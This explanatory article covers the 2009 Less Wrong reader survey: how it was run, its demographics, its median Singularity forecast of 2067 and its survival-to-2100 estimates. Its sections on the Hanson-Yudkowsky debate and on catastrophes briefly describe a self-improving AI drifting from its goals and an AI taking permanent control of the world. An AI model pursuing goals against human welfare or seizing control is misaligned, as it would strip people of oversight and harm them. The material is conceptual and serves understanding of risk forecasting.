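# The 2009 Less Wrong reader survey and its questions on the Singularity

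## How the survey was run and who answered

The 2009 Less Wrong survey was an online questionnaire for readers of Less Wrong, a community blog on human rationality that had opened about two months before. Scott Alexander, who wrote there as Yvain, wrote the questions, collected the answers and reported on 166 respondents in a post titled *Survey Results*. He asked readers who they were and what they believed about subjects from God and foreign aid to the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The best-known results are the median forecast of 2067 for the Singularity, a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world, and the median estimate of an 80% chance that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people.

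Less Wrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog launched in November 2006, according to a history of the site on the EA Forum, a discussion board of the effective altruism movement. The blog's main authors were the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded Less Wrong in early March 2009 and started it off with his old posts, sorted into "sequences" to be read in order. Yvain joined soon afterwards and wrote many posts. The archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for the site, lists seven from 24 to 29 March.

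### Two questionnaires in one spring

Yvain's survey was the first general survey of the site's readership, and later members treat it as the original. Another contributor, Anna Salamon, had put out a questionnaire before him. On 29 March she asked readers to suggest questions. She posted her "Practical rationality questionnaire" in April and closed it on the 18th with 236 responses, seventy more than Yvain would report.

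Salamon wanted to know whether rationality does people any good, so her form asked about happiness, exercise, car accidents and how respondents' earnings compared with those of the people they grew up with. It also asked factual questions, such as how many republics the Soviet Union broke up into, to check whether people's confidence matched their accuracy. She planned to look for correlations first and run more careful experiments later. The work was deliberately rough, and she adjusted some of the wording after 45 people had answered. One sceptic told her at the planning stage that the most she would get was a demographic slice of the readership, which was roughly what Yvain wanted.

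Yvain had begun his own questionnaire but dropped it after seeing Salamon's plan, mistakenly assuming that hers would do the same job. When her form was up, she asked him in the comments what had happened to his survey. He explained, and added that he would probably try again now that he could see the difference. Salamon was sorry she had not spoken up earlier. She had thought his project was a kind of expert elicitation, which would find out what members think about disputed questions, give special attention to those most likely to know, and treat the result as evidence about what is true. That is more ambitious than a headcount and places much greater demands on the sample.

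Yvain's first call, "Excuse Me, Would You Like to Take a Survey?", probably dates from the second half of April, since LessWrong's list of its 2009 posts places it between Salamon's questionnaire and the posts of May. "Return of the Survey" then relaunched the survey, and the results followed.

The results post paraphrases the questions instead of reprinting them, so their wording can only be inferred from those paraphrases and from remarks by readers who had seen the questions. One reader asked whether "spiritual", one of the religious options, meant a belief in the supernatural or a mysticism compatible with science. The same reader asked for a definition of "supernatural" and wondered how much of the universe the question about aliens covered. The results post refers to the "observable Universe", and another reader later recalled that the form had asked about something supernatural happening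 within the universe. Yvain may well have taken some of the first reader's advice before the relaunch.

He published the results in May 2009, according to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, a later thread. The thread also lists turnouts for later surveys: 1,090 in December 2011, 1,195 in December 2012, 1,636 in January 2014, 1,503 in January 2015, 3,083 in May 2016 and about 300 in 2017. A smaller demographic survey followed in 2020, according to a commenter on *10 Fun Questions for LessWrongers*.

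### From written answers to numbers

Yvain analyzed the responses in SPSS, a statistics package. He said he was not a statistician and invited corrections. Much of the work was interpreting answers, because many questions had a blank box where a list of options would have worked better. People wrote sentences, jokes and, on politics, what he called manifestos. He assigned these answers to the nearest category where he could and left out the rest. He warned that anyone who repeated the analysis would get slightly different figures.

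Turning answers into numbers could involve a lot of rounding. When asked how much of Overcoming Bias they had read, respondents wrote things like "most of it". Yvain counted "most" as 75% and "a bit" as 25%, and got an average of about half the blog, with slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's. He called the procedure unscientific, and the average supports no conclusion more precise than "a lot, but not all".

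He also uploaded the data as a spreadsheet so that readers could check his work. He first removed twelve people who wanted to stay private and, on request, deleted a few others' karma (the score members earn from other readers' votes). He also shuffled the rows so that nobody could match them to the order in which people had commented that they had taken the survey. A reader then pointed out in the thread under *Survey Results* that the file still had its timestamp column, which meant the rows could be put back in order.

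The post does not make clear whether Yvain counted the 166 respondents before or after removing the twelve. If he counted afterwards, at least 178 people filled in the form. If he counted first, the public file should hold only 154 people. The difference hardly matters for the percentages unless the twelve were very unlike the rest.

Readers caught at least one error in the post. Yvain had written that a correlation of 0.453 between two answers meant that one explained 45% of the variation in the other. The correct share is the square of the correlation, about 21%, and the post no longer has the mistaken sentence. It still gives the 15 deontologists (people who judge acts by duties and rules) as 9% of the 128 respondents who named a moral theory. The correct figure is nearly 12%, and the 9% comes from dividing by all 166 respondents. Errors of this size do not change the overall results,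 but the counts are safer to use than the percentages.

In his write-up, Yvain skipped the questions he did not know how to analyze. Occupation seems to have been one of them. Readers discussed respondents' professions, presumably from the spreadsheet, but the write-up has no figures for them.

### Who answered

The respondents were young, with a mean age of 27.2 and a median of 25. A quarter were under about 22, and a quarter were over 30. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the ages spread around the mean, was 7.7 years. The youngest respondent was 16 and the oldest was 60, more than four standard deviations above the mean. A few older people like that are enough to pull the mean above the median.

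For most other questions, Yvain reported simple counts. The number of usable answers varies by question because people skipped some or wrote something he could not classify.

| Question | Usable answers | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 166 | 160 male, 5 female, 1 undisclosed |
| Race | 158 | 148 white, 6 Asian, 2 Hispanic, 1 Black, 1 Middle Eastern |
| Relationships | 165 | 55 single and looking, 40 single and not looking, 40 in a relationship, 29 married, 1 divorced |
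| Politics | 138 | 62 libertarian, 53 liberal, 17 socialist, 6 conservative |
| Religion | 164 | 134 atheist and not spiritual, 5 atheist and spiritual, 14 agnostic, 11 believers in a supreme being |
| Moral theory | 128 | 94 consequentialist, 15 deontologist, 5 virtue ethicist, 14 who did not believe in morality |

More than 96% of the respondents were men, and about 94% of those who gave a race were white. The lack of women surprised few people on the site, where an essay posted that spring had already listed nine possible causes of the gender imbalance in rationalist communities. Only five women responded, too few to support conclusions about women on Less Wrong as a group. In the next survey, which Yvain reported in *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 92 of 1,090 respondents were women, or 8.4%.

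Upbringing does not explain why most respondents were atheists. Of 164 respondents, 139 called themselves atheists of one kind or the other, but only 9 of the 166 came from explicitly atheist families. Another 77 (46%) came from families at least as religious as average, including 24 who described their families as extremely religious. Among the 106 who named a family religion, 92 had a Christian background. Either these readers had left their parents' religion in large numbers before they found the site, or the site had helped them leave it, and one survey is not enough to tell which.

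Twenty-eight people gave no answer about their politics that Yvain could use. A commenter from France also pointed out that "libertarian" there traditionally means a left-wing anarchist, while an American libertarian would be called a liberal. The figure of 45% libertarians therefore depends on everyone having read the word in the American sense, as a supporter of free markets and a small state, though most of them probably did.

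Another reader found the respondents' politics hard to reconcile with their ethics. Of those who named a moral theory, 73% were consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, but this reader argued that libertarianism usually rests on rights and proper procedure, whatever the results. Others answered that the case for libertarianism in the writing they knew, much of it by economists, rests on results: governments do worse than people left to arrange their own affairs. If Less Wrong attracted that kind of libertarian, there is no contradiction. The ethics question offered a choice between ordinary consequentialism and Yudkowsky's version. The consequentialists split about evenly between them, but many complained that they did not know what Yudkowsky's version was. Five people wrote in virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and objected that it was not an option.

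Respondents had spent an average of 13.6 months in the community, with a standard deviation of 9.2. The question covered both Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias. Less Wrong was at most two and a half months old, so many respondents must have come from Overcoming Bias, which was 30 months old in May 2009. Even if all these veterans had been reading since Overcoming Bias opened, and all the newcomers since Less Wrong opened, the veterans would have to make up about two in five respondents to produce that average. Few readers find a blog on its first day, so the true share was probably well above half. The average respondent spent about 31 minutes a day on the site, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Since time spent cannot be negative, a spread that large suggests many brief visitors and a few people who stayed for hours.

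The longest worry in the comments was about how the group's makeup might affect its thinking. One reader was uneasy about the low average age and the number of people in computing and engineering. This reader suspected that engineers turn up too often among believers in junk science because they work with designed systems, where a little evidence can reveal the whole plan, and reason the same way about things nobody designed. The reader worried that Less Wrong could become an echo chamber in which local agreement hides a growing distance from the outside world. The reader's example was the Shangri-La diet, a weight-loss method then popular on the site, which the reader was trying while suspecting it was pseudoscience.

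Another commenter disputed the part about clever people going astray outside their own field, saying that the history of science does not show it. The first reader cited the chemist Linus Pauling's claims for vitamin C, but conceded that a couple of cases and some anecdotes were weak evidence, which was the fault the warning had described.

The survey supports the description of the group, at least for those who volunteered to answer, but it is weaker evidence on whether the site was an echo chamber. Respondents nearly all agreed on religion, as one would expect in an echo chamber, but one would also expect this on a blog whose main author wrote against religion and so attracted readers who already agreed. They were more divided on politics, with about as many liberals as libertarians and a smaller number of socialists. One of the site's few women joked that the brainwashing must have worked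 better than she had realized, because she was near the average on many questions where she had expected to be an outlier.

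## When respondents expected the Singularity

Yvain asked readers whether they accepted Yudkowsky's or Hanson's version of the Singularity, and in what year it might happen. Both versions start from machines that can do the work of human minds. Yudkowsky expected one such machine to improve itself until it was far more capable than everyone else, while Hanson expected huge numbers of them to make the world economy grow many times faster.

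Many respondents probably already knew the arguments. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated them in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, a few months before the survey. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013) collects the posts.

### The two versions

Yudkowsky's version descends from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In *What I Think If Not Why*, a post from late 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI at some point in its development becomes able to improve itself, and that its abilities then shoot up to near the limit of its hardware. The community called this "foom".

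Yudkowsky did not expect every program that changes itself to do this. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, can make itself faster by compiling its own code. Repeating the process gains nothing, because the faster compiler still produces the same output. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, which summarizes his post of 1 December 2008, a process that is good at improving other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when applied to itself. He thought steady progress at a human pace very unlikely. Commenters were less sure. One suggested that an AI might improve only some of its parts and then stall. Another pointed out that programs had been helping to improve programs for decades, and saw no reason for a sudden jump.

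Yudkowsky also thought that a foom would go badly by default. An AI that altered itself haphazardly could drift from its original goals, and once it learned to improve itself reliably, it would keep whatever goals it had by then. He wanted someone to build an AI that could guarantee its goals would stay the same through any number of changes.

Hanson's version is about growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by very fast and uneven change. He counts at least two so far. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. After the Industrial Revolution, the world economy doubled about every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry.

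Hanson wrote that if the next jump were of similar size, the economy would double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

Hanson argued that improving a single industry would not be enough to cause such a jump, because each is a small part of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he put at less than 10% of US output. Improving labor would have a larger effect, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. His favored route was whole brain emulation, which would involve scanning a human brain in fine detail, modeling how each part of each neuron turns inputs into outputs, and running the model on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands.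 Firms could copy trained workers instead of waiting for children to grow up, and the workers would get cheaper as fast as computers do. A growing economy would also spend more on computers, which would speed up their improvement.

Hanson's forecast does not require a machine smarter than a person, and he said that it does not depend on how fast machine intelligence improves. He was less certain than the published article suggests, and told his blog readers that his last draft had said only that such a break "may" come.

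Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, as well as about speed. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson described a foom that took two years. If people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that this was still a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is hard but not unheard of. He could accept a slower takeoff as long as one project pulled ahead. Hanson expected nobody to pull that far ahead, because improvements come from many people and firms using and refining each other's tools. He starts "Fund UberTool?", the first post in their collection, by observing that tools have long helped to improve other tools.

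Of the 114 respondents with an opinion, 85 (75%) chose Yudkowsky's version and 29 (25%) chose Hanson's. This is unsurprising, because Yudkowsky founded the site and respondents had read slightly more of his posts than of Hanson's. *Survey Results* does not separate the other 52 respondents, who may have rejected both versions, had no view or skipped the question. It also does not break the dates down by version, so the forecast year combines answers about two different events, though judging by the vote, most were about Yudkowsky's version.

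### A mean of 9,899

The mean answer to the second question was the year 9,899. Yvain blamed one person who had "insisted on putting 100,000 AD" and recommended using the median, which was mid-2067. He was right to recommend the median, but that one answer does not account for the mean.

If everyone else's answers averaged 2100, one answer of 100,000 would exceed that average by 97,900 years. With 114 answers, it would raise the mean by about 860 years, to just short of the year 3000. It could raise the mean to 9,899 only if 12 or 13 people had answered. Yvain did not say how many people gave a year, but it must have been many more than that.

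Something else must have pushed the mean up. With 114 answers, eight more people writing 100,000 would have been enough, or one person writing a number close to 800,000. More simply, the odd answer may have been a million, and a zero was left out in the write-up. The table shows the mean that each outlier would produce, again assuming everyone else averaged 2100.

| People who gave a year | Mean with one answer of 100,000 | Mean with one answer of 1,000,000 |
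|---|---|---|
| 114 | 2,959 | 10,854 |
| 128 | 2,865 | 9,896 |
| 166 | 2,690 | 8,111 |

If about 128 of the 166 people answered, which is believable, a single answer of one million would give almost exactly the mean that Yvain reported. A lost zero is therefore plausible but not certain, since several large answers could add up to the same total.

The public spreadsheet should show which it was, unless the person responsible was one of the twelve who asked for privacy. *LessWrong and cryonics*, a statistical analysis that pools several years of survey files, counts 153 rows for 2009, so Yvain very probably removed those twelve after counting his 166 respondents.

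Extreme answers barely affect the median, which would be the same whether the largest answer was 3000 or a billion. If respondents gave whole years, the half-year in "mid-2067" comes from having an even number of answers and averaging the two in the middle, for example 2065 and 2070, so it doesn't indicate precision.

### What the median leaves out

A median date covers only people who gave a date. It leaves out those who think the Singularity will never happen, which makes the group look more confident than it is.

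The size of the effect depends on how many people left the question blank because they expected no Singularity, which is unknown for 2009. If, hypothetically, 114 people gave a year and another 52 left the question blank for that reason, those 52 could be counted as "never" and placed after the dated answers. The median of all 166 would then fall between the 83rd and 84th answers, about 73% of the way through the 114 dates. That would make it later than 2067, possibly by decades. Some of the real blanks must have come from people who had no idea or were in a hurry, so the true correction is probably smaller.

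Yvain's write-up describes the 2009 question only as asking for a year in which the Singularity "might take place", which could mean the most likely year, the earliest plausible one or the midpoint of a range. In 2011 he asked more precisely for a year with an even chance of the Singularity "falling before or after" it, and told people to leave the box blank if they thought it would never happen.

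Even this was ambiguous for anyone unsure whether the Singularity would happen at all. For example, a respondent might see a 30% chance of a Singularity by 2060, 50% by 2300 and 60% of it ever happening. If the question assumes that the Singularity will happen, the right answer is 2060, because 30% is half of 60%. If it asks when the overall chance reaches 50%, the right answer is 2300. In the 2011 thread, a respondent who saw slightly less than a 50% chance of the Singularity ever happening asked what to write, because no year is correct on the second reading and a blank would suggest far more certainty than the respondent had.

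Another commenter pointed out that this could skew an average, because someone who puts the total chance of a Singularity at 50.01% and takes the question literally has to name an extremely distant year. The respondent who gave the 2009 outlier may have been joking, but could also have been a careful doubter following the instructions as they understood them.

At least two respondents in 2011, however, said they guessed a year only because a blank answer meant "never". The median included their guesses.

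### The 2011 answers and the number 2100

The median answer in the 2011 survey was 2080. A quarter of the answers were 2050 or earlier and a quarter were 2150 or later. Yvain again called the mean useless and wrote in *2011 Survey Results* that the Singularity had "gotten later" since 2009.

The expected date became about 13 years later over two and a half years, but this could have happened without many people changing their minds, because at most 166 of the 1,090 people in the 2011 survey (15%) could have taken the 2009 survey. The newcomers may have expected a later date, particularly as people with closer ties to the community tended to give earlier ones. The 2011 survey's clearer wording may also have changed some answers.

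Chance could also account for part of the shift. If the 2011 answers were spread evenly between the quartiles, a random sample of 114 people who gave a year in that survey would have a median between about 2069 and 2106 95% of the time. The 2009 median is just outside that range, but the calculation is too rough to settle whether the two groups really differed, because people favor round years.

Respondents in 2011 were more worried about anchoring, the tendency to guess closer to a number seen earlier. The question about survival to 2100 came before the Singularity question, and several people suspected that it had made them think of 2100. One had read a warning about this in the comments, laughed at the idea that it could affect a Less Wrong reader, and then could not think of any other year. They tried concentrating on 1776, but their answer stayed at 2100. Another respondent gave a much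 earlier year than they would have expected from their own previous comments.

Yvain changed the order of the questions after 104 people had answered. He later compared the answers from before and after the change using a t-test, which checks whether two groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain. He found no significant difference, and the small difference he did find was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would produce.

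This result is less reassuring than it sounds. A t-test compares means, and a few enormous answers had already made the mean for this question useless. Yvain does not mention removing them, and if he left them in, they could easily have hidden a shift of ten or twenty years. Anchoring could also have drawn people who would have said 2050 up towards 2100 and people who would have said 2300 down towards it, which would narrow the spread of the answers but might leave the average unchanged. A better check would compare the medians and quartiles of the two groups, much as one respondent had asked Yvain to do. The 2009 survey also asked about survival to 2100, but nobody ran even a t-test on it.

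### Forecasts and lifetimes

A commenter on the 2011 results suggested another explanation for the dates, the Maes-Garreau law. Named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, it claims that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive at the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy them. If the law held on Less Wrong, the median forecast would be better evidence of what respondents hoped for than of when the Singularity would happen.

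The commenter thought the law failed. The median respondent was 25 and could expect to live about another 50 years, until 2061, but the median forecast was 2080, 19 years later. The commenter concluded that either these readers expected medicine to extend their lives considerably or the law was not very reliable.

Others objected to using average life expectancy. One argued that the relevant limit is the longest life a person can reasonably hope for, perhaps 95 years. Someone aged 25 in 2011 turns 95 in 2081, one year after the median forecast, so on this reading the law fits almost perfectly. The 2009 figures fit less well, because the median respondent was also 25 and would be about 83 in 2067, past the average life expectancy but well short of 95.

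An argument whose result depends on the choice of lifespan is a weak test of the law. The law is about individuals and implies that older people should give earlier dates because they have less time left. Comparing each respondent's age with their forecast would test this directly. Yvain came close in 2009, when he correlated nearly everything with everything else and listed the significant results. The list doesn't include a correlation between age and Singularity year, but the data contained an answer of 100,000 or more, so an ordinary correlation could easily have missed a real connection.

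### Later answers

The 2012 survey again asked for a year, with a clear instruction to assume that the Singularity will happen. Yvain left the result out of *2012 Survey Results*. A reader going through the raw answers had to discard entries such as 30, 1800 and 2,147,483,647, the largest whole number that many computer programs can store. Yvain estimated that only about 500 of the roughly 1,200 respondents had taken the previous survey, so a change in the median from that survey would again have reflected both changed opinions and new respondents.

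Some forecasters have since predicted major steps in AI much earlier than the 2009 respondents expected the Singularity. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems overtaking the best human AI researchers in 2027.

The scenario and the survey date different events, so the forty years between 2027 and 2067 do not directly measure a change of opinion. An AI that can take over AI research is close to the starting point of Yudkowsky's version, and anyone who accepts that version would expect the rest to follow quickly. Hanson's version requires the world economy to double in weeks or months, which could happen well after machines outperform human researchers.

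## Survival to 2100 and other beliefs

Yvain also asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The mean answer was 73.1% and the median 80%, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points. The median implies a 20% chance of such a catastrophe, or about one chance in 400 each year if the risk is spread evenly over the 91 years from 2009 to 2100. The mean was lower than the median because some respondents were much more pessimistic than the rest.

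### What the question measured

Readers discussed the answers as estimates of existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Yvain's question used a different criterion, the share of people killed by a fixed date.

Under his wording, a plague that killed 95% of people would count as a catastrophe, even though the survivors might rebuild. With a population the size of 2009's, about 340 million people would survive, roughly as many as were alive a thousand years ago. Neither a disaster in 2101 nor an AI that took permanent control of the world while killing few people would count, although such an AI could ruin humanity's prospects for good.

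The answers also cover every cause, from nuclear war to disease, so they are not estimates of the risk from AI and at most set an upper limit on it. Someone who put the total at 20% could not consistently give more than a 20% chance to an AI killing nine-tenths of humanity before 2100. That answer would not limit the chance they gave to an AI taking over without mass killing, or doing its damage later.

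That ceiling seems inconsistent with the answers about the Singularity. Most respondents with a view sided with Yudkowsky, who expected a takeoff to go badly by default, and the median date of 2067 is more than thirty years before 2100. Anyone who was sure of all this would have put survival far below 80%. Respondents may have expected somebody to solve the problem in time, or agreed with Yudkowsky about the speed of a takeoff but not about its danger. The medians also come from separate questions, so perhaps few respondents held all of these views.

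### Which catastrophe people feared

One reader of *Survey Results* was puzzled by a respondent who named an asteroid strike as the "most severe" existential risk, yet gave humanity only a 70% chance of surviving the century. So Yvain had apparently asked people to pick the worst risk, although his write-up gives no totals for that question.

One commenter objected that most astronomers put the odds of an asteroid strike below one in 1,000, and asked for the respondent's 299 other ideas for ending the human race. If no risk is larger than one in 1,000, it takes at least 300 of them to add up to 30%, or about 357 if they are independent, because some would overlap. Others defended the respondent, arguing that somebody might steer an asteroid at the Earth on purpose and that a careful estimate should leave room for disasters nobody has thought of. "Severe" might also mean deadliest, and an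 asteroid could kill everyone where a plague would leave survivors.

The nearest published ranking is in *2011 Survey Results*. That year Yvain asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. One option was unfriendly AI, the community's term for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare.

| Disaster | Votes | Share of 1,090 respondents |
|---|---|---|
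| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 17.8% |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 16.5% |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 13.9% |
| Ecological collapse | 145 | 13.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 12.3% |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 8.2% |
| Asteroid | 46 | 4.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 4.2% |

Yvain's post lists ecological collapse at 12.3%, which does not match its 145 votes. The two kinds of pandemic together received 26%, well ahead of AI.

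Although 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's sequences, only 16.5% picked unfriendly AI. One commenter thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the dangers of AI. The commenter wondered whether the issue was too hard for most people, whether the institute had explained it badly, or whether the crowd was right. Another reader replied that if 83.5% had picked AI, people would probably have called it groupthink. Someone else had expected Less Wrong readers to overestimate the danger, since it was part of the reason the site existed, but now thought it less likely that they did.

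The vote was a poor test of the institute's message, because Yvain had asked for the most likely disaster, not the most worrying one. A respondent could think unfriendly AI was half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times worse. One who had given 2350 for the Singularity explained that AI was therefore unlikely to cause a disaster before 2100, however dangerous it might be when it came. Others pointed out that the institute's work could matter even if unfriendly AI was a minor threat, because if some other disaster was likely to come first, a friendly AI might be the best protection against it.

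The charge of groupthink is harder to dismiss. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* combined karma, reading of the sequences and time in the community into one measure of involvement, and compared it with the answers of 822 respondents. The more involved members were more likely to name unfriendly AI and gave humanity lower odds of reaching 2100. This pattern would appear if good arguments persuaded the people who read them, but also if members copied one another or doubters left.

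### The other probabilities

Yvain reported eleven probabilities in all, given here in percent.

| Claim | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity reaches 2100 without the catastrophe | 73.1 | 80 |
| Aliens exist in the observable universe | 70.3 | 90 |
| Humans are causing global warming | 69.4 | 80 |
| The many-worlds interpretation is more or less correct | 55.7 | 65 |
| Aliens exist in our galaxy | 40.9 | 35 |
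| Drugs let the current generation live beyond 1,000 | 29.2 | 20 |
| An average person frozen today is successfully revived | 22.3 | 10 |
| We live in a simulation | 16.9 | 5 |
| A creator God exists | 4.2 | 0 |
| Something supernatural exists | 4.1 | 0 |
| Some revealed religion is true | 3.8 | 0 |

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky had argued for it at length on Overcoming Bias, and the median respondent thought it was probably right.

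Respondents disagreed most about aliens. The standard deviation of their answers was 35.7 points for aliens in the universe and 38.5 for aliens in the galaxy. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so the answers must have clustered towards the two ends. Yvain noticed that many people had put more than 99.9% and many others less than 0.1%.

He guessed that the low answers came from readers of Hanson's argument about the "Great Filter". Nobody has seen a civilization spread across the stars, so Hanson reasoned that at least one step between dead matter and such a civilization must be extremely unlikely. That step could be in our past, such as the origin of life, or ahead of us, such as surviving our own technology.

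A commenter did not remember the form limiting the question to intelligent beings. If the form did not, some of the spread could come from people thinking of microbes. But Yvain listed the 2011 question as one about intelligent life, and the median for the universe was again 90%, so the ambiguity probably made little difference.

### Cryonics

Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Yvain had the impression that it got overwhelming support whenever it came up on the site, but only three respondents had signed up. Of the 161 who had not, 99 were still considering it, 51 had decided against it and 11 had never thought about it.

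One reader called the mean estimate of 22.3% enormous and close to what cryonics salesmen claim, linking to an essay on the website of Alcor, a company that freezes people. Another commenter quoted the essay's estimates of 15% under the most favorable assumptions and 0.23% under pessimistic ones. The survey's mean was therefore above the essay's highest estimate, though its median of 10% was below it. Commenters disagreed about how much to trust the essay's figures. One said that cryonics salesmen tend to be amateur rationalists trying to report their beliefs honestly. The first reader replied that the people who go into cryonics are those who already think it will work.

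The other respondents may have reported their beliefs accurately even though only three people had signed up for cryonics. One commenter pointed out that cryonics can be worth buying even if it will probably fail, as long as the chance of success is above some threshold. That threshold depends on the price and on how much a person wants to wake up in another century, and Yvain's write-up covers neither. Half the respondents were 25 or younger and had little reason to hurry. Still, 99 people were "considering" signing up when only three had done it, which looks a lot like procrastination. By July, a post on the site had "cryocrastination" in its title.

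Belief and action also did not match in 2011, when the more involved members in the commenter's analysis gave frozen people a lower chance of revival than other respondents did but were more likely to have signed up for cryonics or to be considering it.

### Signs of poor probability judgement

Several readers thought the answers were embarrassing for a site that was supposed to teach people to handle probabilities well. For example, the mean probability for a creator God was 4.2%, higher than the 4.1% for anything supernatural. If a creator God is supernatural, the first probability cannot be higher than the second. A commenter on *Survey Results* concluded that some members had "yet to overcome the conjunction fallacy", the mistake of rating a specific claim as more likely than a general one that includes it.

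The wording may excuse these respondents if, as one reader remembered, the question about the supernatural covered only the supernatural within the universe. A God who created the universe and then left it alone would then count as God but not as supernatural. Other readers suggested a creator that was part of nature, or one that no longer exists. But few respondents can have counted natural creators, such as the programmers of a simulation, as God, because the mean probability given for living in a simulation was 16.9%, four times the mean for God.

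The gap is also only a tenth of a point. Across 166 people, that adds up to less than 17 points, so a single person who answered 20% for God and 3% for the supernatural could have caused it. One respondent reported giving God the higher probability at first, then noticing and changing the answers, but could not explain how it had happened.

The wording defence does not apply to the next survey, because *2011 Survey Results* describes God as "a supernatural creator of the universe". The figure for God was still higher than the figure for the supernatural, at 5.64% to 5.38%, though a handful of people could have caused that gap too.

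One commenter complained mainly that many respondents had given probabilities above 99% "based on no good info", especially about aliens and existential risk. A respondent replied that the universe is so large, and the Earth so unlikely to be special, that life elsewhere is nearly certain. Another had given intelligent aliens in our galaxy a 1% chance and asked whether that was overconfident. This respondent had reasoned that few civilizations would exist in this particular period without having either died out or spread everywhere, but on reflection thought the answer had made too little allowance for a mistake in the analysis.

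The complaint is strongest for aliens. When many people put a claim above 99.9% and many others put it below 0.1%, one side is badly mistaken whatever the truth is, unless the two sides understood the question differently. An answer above 99% on survival is harder to show is mistaken, because there was no comparably large group at the opposite extreme. It still implies a risk of less than about one in 9,000 a year, which is very low for a century with nuclear weapons.

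Respondents look better on the one question in the write-up with a known answer. Yvain asked them when Edison patented the lightbulb and how sure they were of being within five years of the right date, 1880. On average they were 26.8% sure, and 30% were within five years. That is good calibration for a group, though Yvain suspected that some who gave the exact year with full confidence had looked it up.

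### Correlations and chance

All the correlations Yvain listed were significant at the 5% level, meaning that two unrelated answers would look at least that strongly connected no more than one time in 20. He warned that with a couple of hundred correlations, many could reach that level by chance.

Twenty questions can be paired in 190 ways. If no two answers were connected, 200 tests at the 5% level would still yield about 200 × 0.05 = 10 "significant" results. Yvain listed roughly two dozen, depending on how one counts them. Some are surely real, such as the link between time in the community and the number of posts read, or the links among the three religious questions. Without the obvious ones, a little over a dozen remain, not many more than would be expected by chance. They include a connection between believing in aliens in the galaxy and believing in man-made global warming, which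 Yvain attributed to coincidence.

A stronger result was that people who thought aliens were more likely to exist in the universe also thought humanity was more likely to survive to 2100 (p = .002). Among 200 independent tests, though, the chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck is about a third. Yvain again attributed the correlation to the Great Filter, reasoning that if there are no other species, something may have killed them off and might kill us too. The same reasoning should apply to aliens in our own galaxy, where their absence is easiest to notice, but he found no such correlation there. The Great Filter can also explain the opposite result, because if aliens are common and none has spread across the stars, the obstacle probably lies ahead of us.

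*2011 Survey Results* reported that people who saw a high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens. Yvain added that he had found the same thing in the previous survey, but he had reported the reverse. Either the relationship changed direction between the surveys or one of the two posts has it backwards, so the second survey does not confirm the first.

Yvain also found that longtime community members who had read many of Yudkowsky's and Hanson's posts were more likely to believe in many-worlds and cryonics. He took this as a sign that the posts were persuasive, and suggested that newcomers who doubted either idea go back and read them. But readers who liked such ideas from the start may have stayed longer and read more. The link with many-worlds appeared again in 2011 and 2012. In 2011, veterans were less likely to believe in cryonics, which Yvain thought could be a fluke,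 and in 2012 he found no effect.

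## What a self-selected sample can show

Yvain's averages could describe three groups. The smallest is the 166 people who answered, and for them the results are a count of their own answers, apart from errors and rounding in the write-up. The next is everyone who read Less Wrong in the spring of 2009. The widest is everyone who was thinking seriously about AI at the time, many of whom had probably never visited the site.

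The survey's response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many readers saw it, and this makes it harder to generalize from respondents to readers. Salamon's questionnaire had drawn more than 230 responses a few weeks earlier, so even if all of Yvain's respondents had also filled in hers, about 70 people who answered her questions did not answer his. That figure leaves out readers who answered neither survey.

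Turnout is also a poor guide to the size of the readership. According to the list in *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, turnout fell by about 90% from the 2016 survey to the next one, much more than the readership is likely to have fallen.

Yvain discussed the people that year's survey missed in *2012 Survey Results*. Many of his acquaintances with close ties to the community had not heard of it until he mentioned it. One used the chat channel more than the site, and another mostly went to meetups. He also cited a count of 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 of his respondents had ever commented. The other 800 or so had either left or not taken part.

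The 2009 survey is even weaker evidence about people who were thinking seriously about AI. In *2011 Survey Results*, only 43 of the 1,090 respondents (3.9%) worked in AI. The same share in 2009 would have been six or seven people, far too few to show what AI researchers expected.

### Chance and selection

People who choose to fill in an open online survey tend to have strong opinions on the subject or time to spare, so a random sample of 1,200 people can be more accurate than an open survey with many more responses.

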